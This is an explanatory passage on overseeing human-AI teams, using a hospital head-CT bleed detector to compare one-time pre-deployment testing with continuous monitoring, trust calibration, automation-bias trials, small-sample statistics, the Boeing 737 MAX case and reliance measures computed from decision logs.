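# Overseeing human-AI teams across their lifecycle or at a single point in time

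## What is a human-AI team, and what does overseeing one involve?

A human-AI team is one or more people and an AI system that depend on each other to complete a shared task. Examples include recruiters who use an automated score to help choose interviewees, air traffic controllers who work with collision-prediction software, and people with diabetes whose pumps adjust their insulin. The AI in these teams makes mistakes, some of which can injure people or lead to unfair treatment, so organisations often assign an overseer to monitor its work and intervene to reduce harm. This work is called human oversight, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems that the law classes as high-risk.

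A hospital, company or regulator overseeing a human-AI team can test it once, before it starts work, and treat the result as settled. Or it can keep testing while the team works, because the software, the people and the work may all change. A single result may become out of date, but repeated testing takes skilled staff away from other work.

### A hospital team that reads head scans

Suppose a hospital sends emergency patients for head CT scans, which are cross-sectional X-ray images. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting such images, checks them for bleeding inside the skull, where a missed finding or a delay can seriously harm the patient. The hospital has bought an AI tool that analyses each scan as it arrives, marks suspect regions, gives a probability of bleeding and moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's list. She looks at the images and the AI's output, decides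 whether there is bleeding and signs the report. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through a case like this in detail.

The company that supplies the tool is the provider, and the hospital that uses it is the deployer. The hospital may not know what data the provider used to train the model, and the provider may not know the hospital's scanners, patients and night rota.

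The rota matters because it affects workload, which is how much attention, time and effort a task demands relative to what a person can give. A queue of scans that two rested radiologists clear comfortably may be too much for one of them at four in the morning.

If the team misses a bleed, someone has to be accountable. Accountability is an identified party's duty to explain and answer for an outcome, with consequences if that party fails to do so. The radiologist who signed the report, the hospital and the provider could each be accountable, but the AI could not. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* that software cannot bear responsibility, so people must sign off consequential decisions.

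Some researchers dislike the word "team" for an arrangement like this. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that calling AI a teammate leads users to expect too much of it, and he prefers words such as "supertools", which make clear that people are in control. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on AI in US military operations from the National Academies, the country's scientific advisory body, considers this objection but keeps the word. It reasons that a soldier depends on a map but the two do not have interdependent roles, whereas a person and an AI system can. The report adds that calling them a team does not imply that the AI is humanlike or that people give up any control.

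The bleeding detector is a borderline case. Gonzalez and colleagues describe a range from static tools, whose recommendations people accept or ignore, to adaptive partners, which change their behaviour in response to their human colleagues. A tool that flags scans sits near the static end. But its ranking determines which scan the radiologist opens first, and its flags affect the patient largely through how she responds to them. This dependence matters more for judging safety than whether the detector is called a tool or a partner.

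### Why the team is the thing to assess

According to the National Academies committee, a team's performance is not the sum of its members' performances. For example, suppose that 100 scans contain a bleed, and that the AI and the radiologist would each find 90 of them working alone. If she accepts every correct flag and reads the 10 unflagged scans as carefully as she always did, she should find about 9 of those, bringing the team's total to about 99, provided that the scans the AI misses are not also harder for people.

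Now suppose the software flags the same 90 scans, but she has fallen into the habit of skimming unflagged scans and finds only 2 of the other 10. The total drops to 92. If she also dismisses 5 correct flags because a run of false alarms has worn out her patience, it drops to 87, which is worse than either would manage alone.

A model's accuracy is not enough to show whether the team is safe. Safety also depends on what engineers call the context of use, which the National Academies committee takes to include the users, their activities, the division of work between people and machines, the range of situations that can arise and the surrounding organisation. Testing the model by itself is still useful because it helps show whether a failure began in the software. It can also rule out a bad model, such as a detector that flags scans at random, before a trial with radiologists.

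### The layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues offer the most detailed recent account of who should oversee what. They developed their framework after cross-disciplinary discussions at a 2025 seminar in Germany and tried it out by filling in a template for four cases: hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and head CT. The framework is a reasoned proposal. The four cases can show that its categories fit, but not that hospitals using them miss fewer bleeds on head CT scans.

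They define human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Because oversight must be deliberate, a colleague who happens to spot an error is not an overseer unless someone has given her the role, the training and a position in the organisation from which she can act. Overseeing consists of monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means checking the system's behaviour and outputs against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Interventions range from correcting a single output to halting the system or retraining the model. An overseer therefore needs both an understanding of what is going wrong and the power to correct it.

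On this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. Gaube and colleagues describe increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes charge when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is harder, because the overseer must recognise a bad output that may look like any other. The most ambitious is synergy, in which the overseer overrides the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, so that person and AI together do better than either would alone. The radiologist who reached 99 scans in the invented example achieved synergy.

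The framework has two main parts, the task layer and the oversight layer. The hospital team's task layer contains the job of finding bleeds, the AI tool, the radiologist who uses it, and the protocols and computer systems around them. The oversight layer contains the job of reducing risk, the people assigned to it, any software that helps them (such as a dashboard or a log of past outputs), and the rules and working hours that govern them. Oversight is a feedback loop. Information flows from the task layer to the overseers, who assess the risk, decide whether to act, intervene if necessary, and watch what their intervention changes.

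Gaube and colleagues then divide the oversight layer into real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. Their head CT case fills these in roughly as follows.

| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers | The radiologist reporting the scan | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies |
| What they watch | The AI's output on one patient's scan | Patterns across many scans, such as alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports | Audit findings, reports of harm, departures from the approved use |
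| When | Continuously, while reading | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents, updates or sudden shifts in performance | At periodic audits, and after serious incidents |
| What they can do | Override or ignore the output, seek a second opinion | Retrain or redesign the tool, change protocols, suspend its use | Order retraining, restrict or withdraw approval |

Gaube and colleagues are not quite consistent about compliance. In their general description, compliance overseers monitor in real time, but in the hospital case they schedule audits and respond to incidents. The hospital version is more believable, since regulators don't watch radiologists as they work.

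These positions are roles, and one person can hold several. The radiologist belongs to the task layer when she uses the tool to read a scan, and to the real-time oversight layer when she rejects one of its flags. The person who checks the AI on each scan is therefore also part of the team whose safety is in question. If her attention slips, real-time oversight will not reveal it, because she is the one providing it. Someone has to look across many scans to notice the lapse. A hospital can thus have a doctor check every AI output and still have assessed the team only once, or never.

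### Trust and reliance

The radiologist's trust in the AI partly determines how hard she looks for its mistakes. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust is the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Reliance, in this case, is following the AI's output. The distinction comes from a theory in social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

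Circumstances often keep people from acting on their trust or distrust of a tool. A radiologist may ignore a tool she trusts because its overlay takes too long to open and the next patient is waiting, or follow one she distrusts because she is too tired to question a high-confidence score. According to Lee and See, trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. A trust questionnaire is therefore no substitute for a record of what people did, and that record does not show what they thought.

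The idea of calibration used below also comes from Lee and See, who credit earlier work for the term. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and can lead to misuse. In one of their examples, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Distrust falls short of the system's capability and can lead to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that might have helped them.

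However, a single overall level of trust is too coarse. The detector might be excellent on clean scans but poor on scans of patients who moved or recently had surgery. A radiologist who trusts it moderately in every case will rely on it too much in some and too little in others. Lee and See call the finer match between trust and capability "specificity". It can apply to a system's separate functions or to changes over time. With high temporal specificity, a person's trust follows changes in the system's capability as they happen. A radiologist without it keeps trusting the tool as much as before, even after an update has changed its behaviour.

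Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust or rely on an AI and how reliable it is in the case at hand. One behavioural measure of it is the reliance slope, the rate at which people accept correct AI advice minus the rate at which they accept wrong advice. Calculating it requires cases where the right answer is known, and on an ordinary shift nobody knows it yet. The hospital can therefore add a seeded case to the workflow, an old scan with a confirmed bleed that the AI failed to flag, and see whether the radiologist catches it.

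Well-calibrated trust does not guarantee good results. The National Academies committee cites work by Erin Chiou and John Lee pointing out that calibration makes no difference if a person and a machine tend to succeed and fail on the same cases. The committee also objects to treating trust as a fixed quantity. It describes trust as a process that develops through repeated interactions and their outcomes, so a measurement on the first day of use reflects views that people have hardly begun to form.

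### From a single assessment to continuous monitoring

A point-in-time assessment is a one-time evaluation, usually done before deployment, whose result people then assume continues to hold. The hospital might have its radiologists read several hundred old scans with and without the tool, compare their answers with confirmed diagnoses, and approve the tool if the team does well enough. This approach has clear advantages, because the assessors know the right answers, can control the conditions, can compare competing products on the same scans, and reach a decision before any patient is at risk. The result holds for as long as the team still resembles the one tested.

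Drift is any change over time in the AI, its inputs, its users or their work that makes an earlier assessment less valid. Engineers often use the word more narrowly. The National Academies committee defines "concept drift" as a change in the relationship between a model's input and output data, which can make its predictions irrelevant or dangerous. The wider sense matters for teams because drift can occur even when a hospital leaves the software unchanged. The hospital may buy a new scanner, lose its two most experienced radiologists or take on emergency patients from a neighbouring town, and the radiologist may get into the habit of skimming.

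Lifecycle oversight is a set of linked assessments at design, at deployment and during use, each of which tests what the earlier ones assumed. Suppose the provider designs the tool on the assumption that radiologists will read unflagged scans in full. The hospital can check before launch whether its own staff do so, and months later whether they still do. Repeating the original accuracy test every year could miss a change in that habit. But evidence from daily work is messier than evidence from a controlled trial, and somebody has to collect it, read it and have the authority to act on it.

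The lifecycle idea comes from human-systems integration, a branch of engineering that is well established in defence procurement. According to the National Academies committee, practitioners analyse and evaluate the human side of a system from the earliest operational concepts through research and development and into operations, aiming for the best performance from the whole system at the lowest total cost of ownership. The committee found that developers had rarely applied these methods to human-AI teams.

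It also criticised the US Department of Defense for testing a technology during development and again in operational trials as it matures, then stopping. The committee judged this reasonable for deterministic systems but unsustainable for systems that contain AI, because developers keep updating the software, small changes can have unexpected effects, and AI has blind spots that staged tests do not check for. It wanted tests with users before each software update, especially when the update changes what they see on the screen.

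The contrast with deterministic systems is not strict, because a frozen neural network can also give the same output every time it receives the same scan. The problem is that good performance on the test scans is weak evidence of how the network will perform on scans that differ even slightly. The committee also gave expert judgement about military systems, though it thought that many of its research objectives applied to civilian ones too.

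An organisation can assess a team once, at fixed intervals, when an event gives it reason to, or continuously. Continuous monitoring, which is ongoing measurement during use, is only one form of lifecycle oversight, and an organisation can combine it with others. The hospital might track the tool's alert rate every day, audit a sample of signed reports twice a year, and test its radiologists on a new set of seeded cases when the provider changes the software or the hospital changes its scanners.

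## What can a single assessment before deployment show?

Before launch, a hospital can use a trial on, say, 400 old scans to learn things that will be hard to learn afterwards. For example, if the trial includes scans that the AI got wrong, the hospital can count how many of those errors people catch. Once the tool is in service, it may take days to find out what a scan really showed, nobody reads scans without the AI any more, and an error that everyone misses may leave no trace in the records.

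Medical researchers have a well-tried design for such trials. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025. Of the 88 that dealt with diagnosis, 67 compared clinicians working alone with clinicians using AI, mostly by having them interpret cases both ways. The researchers typically shuffle the cases or use a crossover, in which half the radiologists might start with the AI and half without it, then swap after a washout period, a gap meant to let them forget the scans. Each radiologist is compared with herself, so the difference can't come from one group having better doctors.

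A fixed test also has institutional advantages. Assessors with no stake in the sale can choose the cases and mark the answers. The test ends on a known date with a decision to approve or refuse, and it leaves a file that investigators can examine if something later goes wrong. Evidence from daily use builds up with no set date for a decision. By the time it reveals a problem, staff may have reorganised their work around the tool, making it hard to withdraw.

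The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a test of this kind to makers of medical devices. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), its guidance on the subject, calls this human factors validation testing. Manufacturers run the test at the end of development to find mistakes in using the device that could cause serious harm. Designers run earlier, "formative" evaluations while they can still change the product cheaply. The guidance is not binding, but it says manufacturers should include human factors data in their applications when mistakes by users could seriously hurt someone. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2026. *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the regulatory consultancy Emergo by UL, reports no fundamental change to what the agency expects of validation testing.

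AI advice fits a little awkwardly into this scheme. The FDA counts a "use error" when the user did something the manufacturer did not expect, harm could follow, and device failure was not the only cause. If a detector and the radiologist both miss a bleed, the device has failed, and so has the check the provider was relying on. That situation never arises in a validation test where the software always works, so the assessors have to plant errors.

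### What happens when the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that did this. Between June and August 2025, researchers in Pakistan recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual references. The researchers randomly assigned half the doctors to receive unaltered recommendations and half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the doctors' reasoning against a rubric.

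The doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). When scored only on whether their leading diagnosis was right, the two groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%.

These averages cover all six cases, but the AI's advice contained errors in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted fall on the cases with errors was about 23 points, twice the overall figure. The doctors were also free to ignore the AI, and about 70% of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. The effect on those who read the bad advice may therefore have been even larger.

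The paper attributes the fall to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough scrutiny. The design does not quite establish this, because no group worked without AI. Doctors in the flawed group received three pieces of bad advice in place of three pieces of good advice, so the trial cannot separate the effect of getting bad advice from the effect of losing good advice. The comparison is still the right one for a hospital that wants to know how much worse its doctors do when the AI is wrong, but the hospital would need a third group, working without AI, to learn whether they would do better without it.

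The loss of good suggestions is a less convincing explanation for the results of a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, discussed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. Losing good suggestions could explain a fall to 20% only if radiologists were remarkably poor at reading mammograms unaided.

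Planted errors can also help an organisation choose between designs. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models' judgements. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The interval is wide, but a hospital could not easily get even this estimate from routine records, because it would not know which recommendations were wrong.

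### Comparing the team with its members

A team can do better than its human members and still do worse than the AI would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports 370 effect sizes from these experiments as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two conditions' average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

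Human-AI combinations outperformed people alone (g = 0.64) but did worse than the better of the people or the AI in each experiment (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

In one set of experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time. In a bird classification task from the same set, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI. If that is right, testing a detector with senior radiologists gives little evidence of how trainees will do with it.

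That meta-analysis mostly covers AI from before generative models became widespread. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since built a pipeline of AI agents that finds new experiments on generative AI, extracts their results and updates the averages. Its October 2026 release covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. On average, human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (−0.35). The pipeline may have introduced errors, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand and relied on a second AI agent for wider checks. But its results agree with the earlier, manual analysis, so the general pattern is unlikely to be an artefact.

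Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes include a measurement of the AI alone. Most experimenters therefore checked whether AI helps people, but not whether people were discarding good advice. A hospital may have legal or ethical reasons to keep a radiologist in charge regardless of the result, but comparing the team with the AI alone still shows where the team is losing accuracy.

The results varied greatly between experiments, more than differences in sample could explain, and the researchers warn that this limits what either average implies for any one application. This is a good argument for a local trial before deployment, because the hospital can't tell from the averages how well its own radiologists would work with the AI.

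### Three tiers of evaluation

Trials with real doctors are slow and expensive, so an organisation can't run one for every product it considers. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tiers of evaluation. The cheapest is standalone benchmarking, which tests the AI by itself to screen for basic capability. The next uses surrogates for the team, such as AI models trained to imitate human users, so that developers can try many designs quickly. The most expensive tests real participants working with the AI. Kulveit and colleagues consider this last tier necessary for full validity, but reserve it mainly for systems approaching deployment.

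They are mainly concerned about the direction of AI research, because they think benchmarks that pit AI against people encourage developers to build replacements for people. But the tiers also make sense as a way to spend a safety budget. The hospital might reject most detectors on published accuracy, compare two or three in simulation, and test only the last one with its radiologists. The first screening has to be loose, though. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues showing that the AI that is most accurate on its own can make for a worse team, because people find it harder to predict when it will fail. A hospital that kept only the most accurate detector after the first tier could discard the one its radiologists would have used best.

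Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that current surrogates probably underrepresent cognitive biases, fatigue, emotional states and the diversity of real users. This is a weakness for safety work because these factors are much of what worries hospitals about night shifts. A simulated radiologist that never tires can help choose a screen layout, but it cannot show that the night shift is safe.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from the company Scale AI that shows what careful testing can achieve without live participants and what it has to assume. The framework evaluates an AI agent together with an oversight policy, a rule for when a human steps in. In the paper's example, agents audit patient records, and the policy decides which audits to accept automatically and which to send to a clinician. The evaluators use one set of cases to find the cheapest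 policy that meets a reliability target. They then freeze the policy and test it on new cases, because a policy chosen for doing well on the first set will tend to look better there than it really is.

Across 16 systems and 750 cases, this procedure exposed differences that a standalone benchmark would have hidden. Working alone, two systems were right on 72.8% and 72.5% of cases. To qualify at a target of 76%, the first needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its audits and the second only 29.6%. However, the procedure uses a model of the human reviewer as an input, and for simple accept-or-review policies the evaluators can replay saved runs of the agent. Chatrath and colleagues say that a qualification holds under stated deployment assumptions. If clinicians skim the audits sent to them, the real system may miss its target even though the software performs as it did in the test.

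### How much a small test can rule out

Manufacturers commonly treat 15 people from each distinct user group as the minimum for a validation test, a number from the FDA's 2016 guidance. Suppose that 15 radiologists each read one seeded case, and all 15 find the bleed that the AI missed. The true failure rate could still be dangerously high.

Let *p* be the true probability that a radiologist from this population misses such a bleed. If the radiologists work independently, the probability that all 15 find it is (1 − *p*)^15. The higher *p* is, the less likely a perfect result becomes. By the usual convention, the test rules out any value of *p* that would have given a perfect result less than 5% of the time. The boundary is where

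(1 − *p*)^15 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

So the test would not have ruled out, at 95% confidence, that the radiologists miss up to about 18% of these bleeds. The true rate may well be much lower.

For a test of any size *n*, the same reasoning gives (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

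| Independent trials with no failures | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% | 20% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

Showing that radiologists miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 seeded readings without a failure. One failure in 15 readings, instead of none, would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 18% to about 28%.

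The FDA's test has a different purpose, so it would be unfair to criticize it for this. If a screen confuses 20% of users, the chance that it will confuse at least one of 15 participants is over 96%. The chance falls to 54% for a problem that affects 5% of users, and to 14% for one that affects 1%. Fifteen people are thus enough to find common design faults. The guidance says that the probability of use errors is very difficult to determine, and tells manufacturers to go by the severity of the possible harm. A result of "no failures in validation" is therefore not an estimate of how often the team will fail.

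Getting each radiologist to read more cases helps, but less than adding the same number of independent results would, because a radiologist who misses one bleed is more likely than her colleagues to miss another. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of results by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases per person and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same person. If 15 radiologists each read 20 seeded cases and *ρ* is a modest 0.1, their 300 results carry about as much information as 103 independent ones. The upper limit after a perfect score is then roughly 3% instead of 1%.

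The hospital also can't simply use 400 ordinary scans, because too few of them would test whether the radiologist can catch the AI's misses. If 40 scans contain a bleed and the AI misses one in ten, only 4 test this. She could find all 4 and have excellent overall accuracy, yet her true miss rate could still be as high as 53% on the bleeds the AI misses, which is where the hospital most needs her.

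### How people behave in a test

Including more AI errors in a test gives the assessors more to count but makes the test less like the job. Half the recommendations in the flawed group of the Pakistani trial contained errors, as did 30% of those after the first ten in the mammography experiment. A radiologist using a good detector might see a bleed that it missed once in several shifts. People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, so a test with many AI errors can make a team look more alert than it will be on the job. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

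Participants may also change their behaviour because they know that someone will mark their answers. A radiologist who suspects that the assessors have planted errors will look for them. In *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for the Pakistani trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned to randomise the order of cases so that doctors would not detect a pattern. This makes it harder to guess which recommendation is wrong, but the doctors still know they are in a study, and they have no patients waiting.

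People often behave differently when a tool is new, and these novelty effects fade as it becomes familiar. Some radiologists will double-check everything an unfamiliar detector produces, while others will be too impressed by it. Kulveit and colleagues cite a finding by Schmutz and colleagues that trust in an AI teammate tends to decline because people overestimate the AI at first. A short test measures only this early reliance, which may be quite different after months of use.

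An assessment at the start may also underrate human-AI teams. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded how much chance participants had to learn. The typical study was a single session of 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback. When participants received explanations from the AI without feedback, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the human or AI alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.3), although the uncertainty interval included zero.

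None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so another feature of those experiments may explain the difference. Still, the difference suggests an easy improvement to the hospital's trial. Radiologists could first practise on a few dozen scans, learning the right answer after each, and then take the test on new ones. The test would cover radiologists who have some idea of when the detector fails, which is closer to what the hospital will have after a few weeks, though it would still miss the effects of complacency.

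### The pilot response Boeing assumed

An assessment can also fail because the assessors build an assumption about people into the test. The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-known example. The system at fault was conventional automation, not AI, and the case is easier to follow because the software did not learn or drift.

Boeing had added a function called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It acted when a sensor indicated that the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too steep. During certification, Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and promptly counteract it, using their controls and, if necessary, an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Partly for that reason, it classed the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and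 requires fewer safeguards.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a Lion Air flight off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both crashes, faulty sensor data made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which took part in the investigations, published a report on the certification assumptions in September 2019. It found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by reproducing only the stabiliser movement, without the sensor failure that would cause it. On the accident flights, that failure also triggered a stall warning that shook the control column, as well as airspeed and altitude alerts. The crews had to work out what was wrong amid these warnings, and the Board concluded that they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

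Boeing had therefore tested people with the right kind of fault before the aircraft entered service, but it left out everything else that would be happening in the cockpit at the time. A hospital makes the same mistake if it tests radiologists with planted missed bleeds in a quiet room and assumes they will catch them just as reliably while the phone rings and the queue grows.

The assumption held for at least one crew. The day before the Lion Air crash, other pilots had faced the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely, with help from an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit. The simulator sessions could not show how often crews could recover, or under what conditions, because they had left out the other alarms.

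The Board mostly recommended improving the assessment done before approval. It wanted Boeing to consider the effect of all the alerts that a failure could produce, and the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, to develop sound methods for validating assumptions about how pilots respond. A more realistic simulator test might have exposed the problem before the aircraft entered commercial service. Evidence from use did not prevent the second accident. After the Lion Air crash, the regulator ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual directing pilots to the runaway-stabiliser procedure, but this still relied on crews recognising the fault in time.

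## How can trust calibration be measured during real work?

A hospital already using its detector could ask its radiologists how much they trust it. Questionnaires are easy to run, and researchers rely on them heavily, but the answers poorly predict what people do with the AI's output.

### Why questionnaires predict reliance poorly

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected 14 articles on how people's trust ratings related to their use of automation. In those that measured how often people used or followed the automation, the weighted average correlation with trust ratings was 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Trust therefore accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour (0.15 squared). Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest came from an experiment with six people.

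Ratings and behaviour also respond differently when the automation gets better or worse. Across the experiments that Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. In an experiment in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, however, participants followed the automation more as it improved and less as it deteriorated, while their trust ratings did not change. A hospital therefore can't fix its questionnaire scores with a standard correction.

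One reason for the mismatch is that people compare the AI with themselves. In Patton's first experiment, a simulated warehouse task, people used the automation more when they trusted it more and had less confidence in their own ability. A survey that measures only trust in the AI misses this self-confidence. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* points out that people may also use automation they know to be flawed because it saves mental effort for other tasks. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more, partly because of social barriers to asking a person.

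Some evidence favours questionnaires. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites work by Yu and colleagues that found a strong relationship between self-reports and behaviour, alongside other studies that did not. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying on the AI more did follow its advice more often, with an overall correlation of 0.425. But within groups that saw the same kind of explanation, the correlations were negative, from −0.17 to −0.35. This could happen if some kinds of explanation made people both report more reliance and follow more advice. A hospital's survey could then show which of two departments relies more on the AI, if their screens give different kinds of explanation, but be misleading about which radiologists within each department rely on it more.

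Even a survey that predicted reliance perfectly would not show whether radiologists rely on the AI in the right cases. Surveys are best used to decide when to look further. In the eye-tracking studies that Patton reviewed, people who trusted the automation more checked it somewhat less (a correlation of −0.31), so a sudden rise in reported trust is a reason to examine how carefully radiologists are reading.

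### What to count instead

*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) proposes calculating reliance from logs of individual decisions. For each case, the log must include the right answer (*y*), the person's first judgement (*h*₀), the AI's answer (*a*), the person's final decision (*h*₁) and the times of key events. *N* is the number of cases, and Pr is the proportion of cases.

| Measure | Formula | What the log must contain |
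|---|---|---|
| Accept-on-correct | Pr(*h*₁ = *a*, given *a* = *y*) | AI answer, final decision, right answer |
| Accept-on-wrong | Pr(*h*₁ = *a*, given *a* ≠ *y*) | The same |
| Reliance slope | Accept-on-correct − accept-on-wrong | The same |
| Changed-to-wrong | (cases where *h*₀ = *y* but *h*₁ ≠ *y*) ÷ *N* | First judgement, final decision, right answer |
| Regret against the better of human and AI | (cases where *h*₀ = *y* or *a* = *y*, minus cases where *h*₁ = *y*) ÷ *N* | All four answers |
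| Intervention latency | Average of (time of confirming or overriding − time the AI output appeared) | Times only |

A reliance slope of 1 means the team accepts all correct advice and no wrong advice. At 0, the team is equally likely to accept correct and wrong advice. A negative slope would mean the team is more likely to accept wrong advice than correct advice.

Regret separates errors the team could have avoided from those it could not. Suppose the radiologist's first judgement, the AI or both were right on 980 of 1,000 scans, but the final report was right on only 925. Regret is the difference, 55 scans or 5.5%. The hospital might recover some of those 55 by changing how the radiologist and the AI work together, whereas the other 20 need a better AI or a better-trained radiologist. Any scans where both were wrong at first but the final report was right reduce this difference, so regret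 can slightly understate the number of avoidable errors.

Changed-to-wrong is meant to measure the damage that AI advice does. Lee also lists a measure called "AI-harm", but its formula counts exactly the same cases. Neither formula accounts for whether the AI was wrong. If the radiologist and the AI both saw a bleed and she then changed her mind, the case would still count as harm by the AI. A hospital that wants to attribute errors to the advice should count only cases where the AI was wrong (*a* ≠ *y*).

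Intervention latency is the only measure in the table that can be calculated without knowing the right answer. A very short time may mean that the radiologist accepted the output without looking, or that the scan was easy. Timing has to start when she sees the output. The detector analyses scans as they arrive, so timing from then would mostly measure how long the scan waited in the queue.

Lee's framework synthesizes existing measures, and the paper reports no new data. It calls for testing in particular fields, and a hospital should do some of that testing before it sets alarms based on any of these measures.

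### Two teams with the same score

An invented example shows what the reliance slope measures that accuracy does not. Two teams each make 1,000 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right in 900 of them. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice always produces the right answer. Team A accepts 95% of correct advice and 30% of wrong advice. Team B accepts 100% of correct advice and 75% of wrong advice.

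| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 855 of 900 | 900 of 900 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 70 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Right decisions | 925 (92.5%) | 925 (92.5%) |
| Reliance slope | 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 | 1.00 − 0.75 = 0.25 |
| Right decisions if the AI is right in only 800 cases | 760 + 140 = 900 (90%) | 800 + 50 = 850 (85%) |

A hospital that looked only at accuracy would give both teams the same score and approve them. But if the AI's accuracy later fell to 80%, perhaps because of a new scanner, team A would make 100 errors and team B would make 150.

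The general formula shows where the difference comes from. Let *q* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the accept-on-correct rate and *w* the accept-on-wrong rate. Then

team accuracy = *q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *w*)

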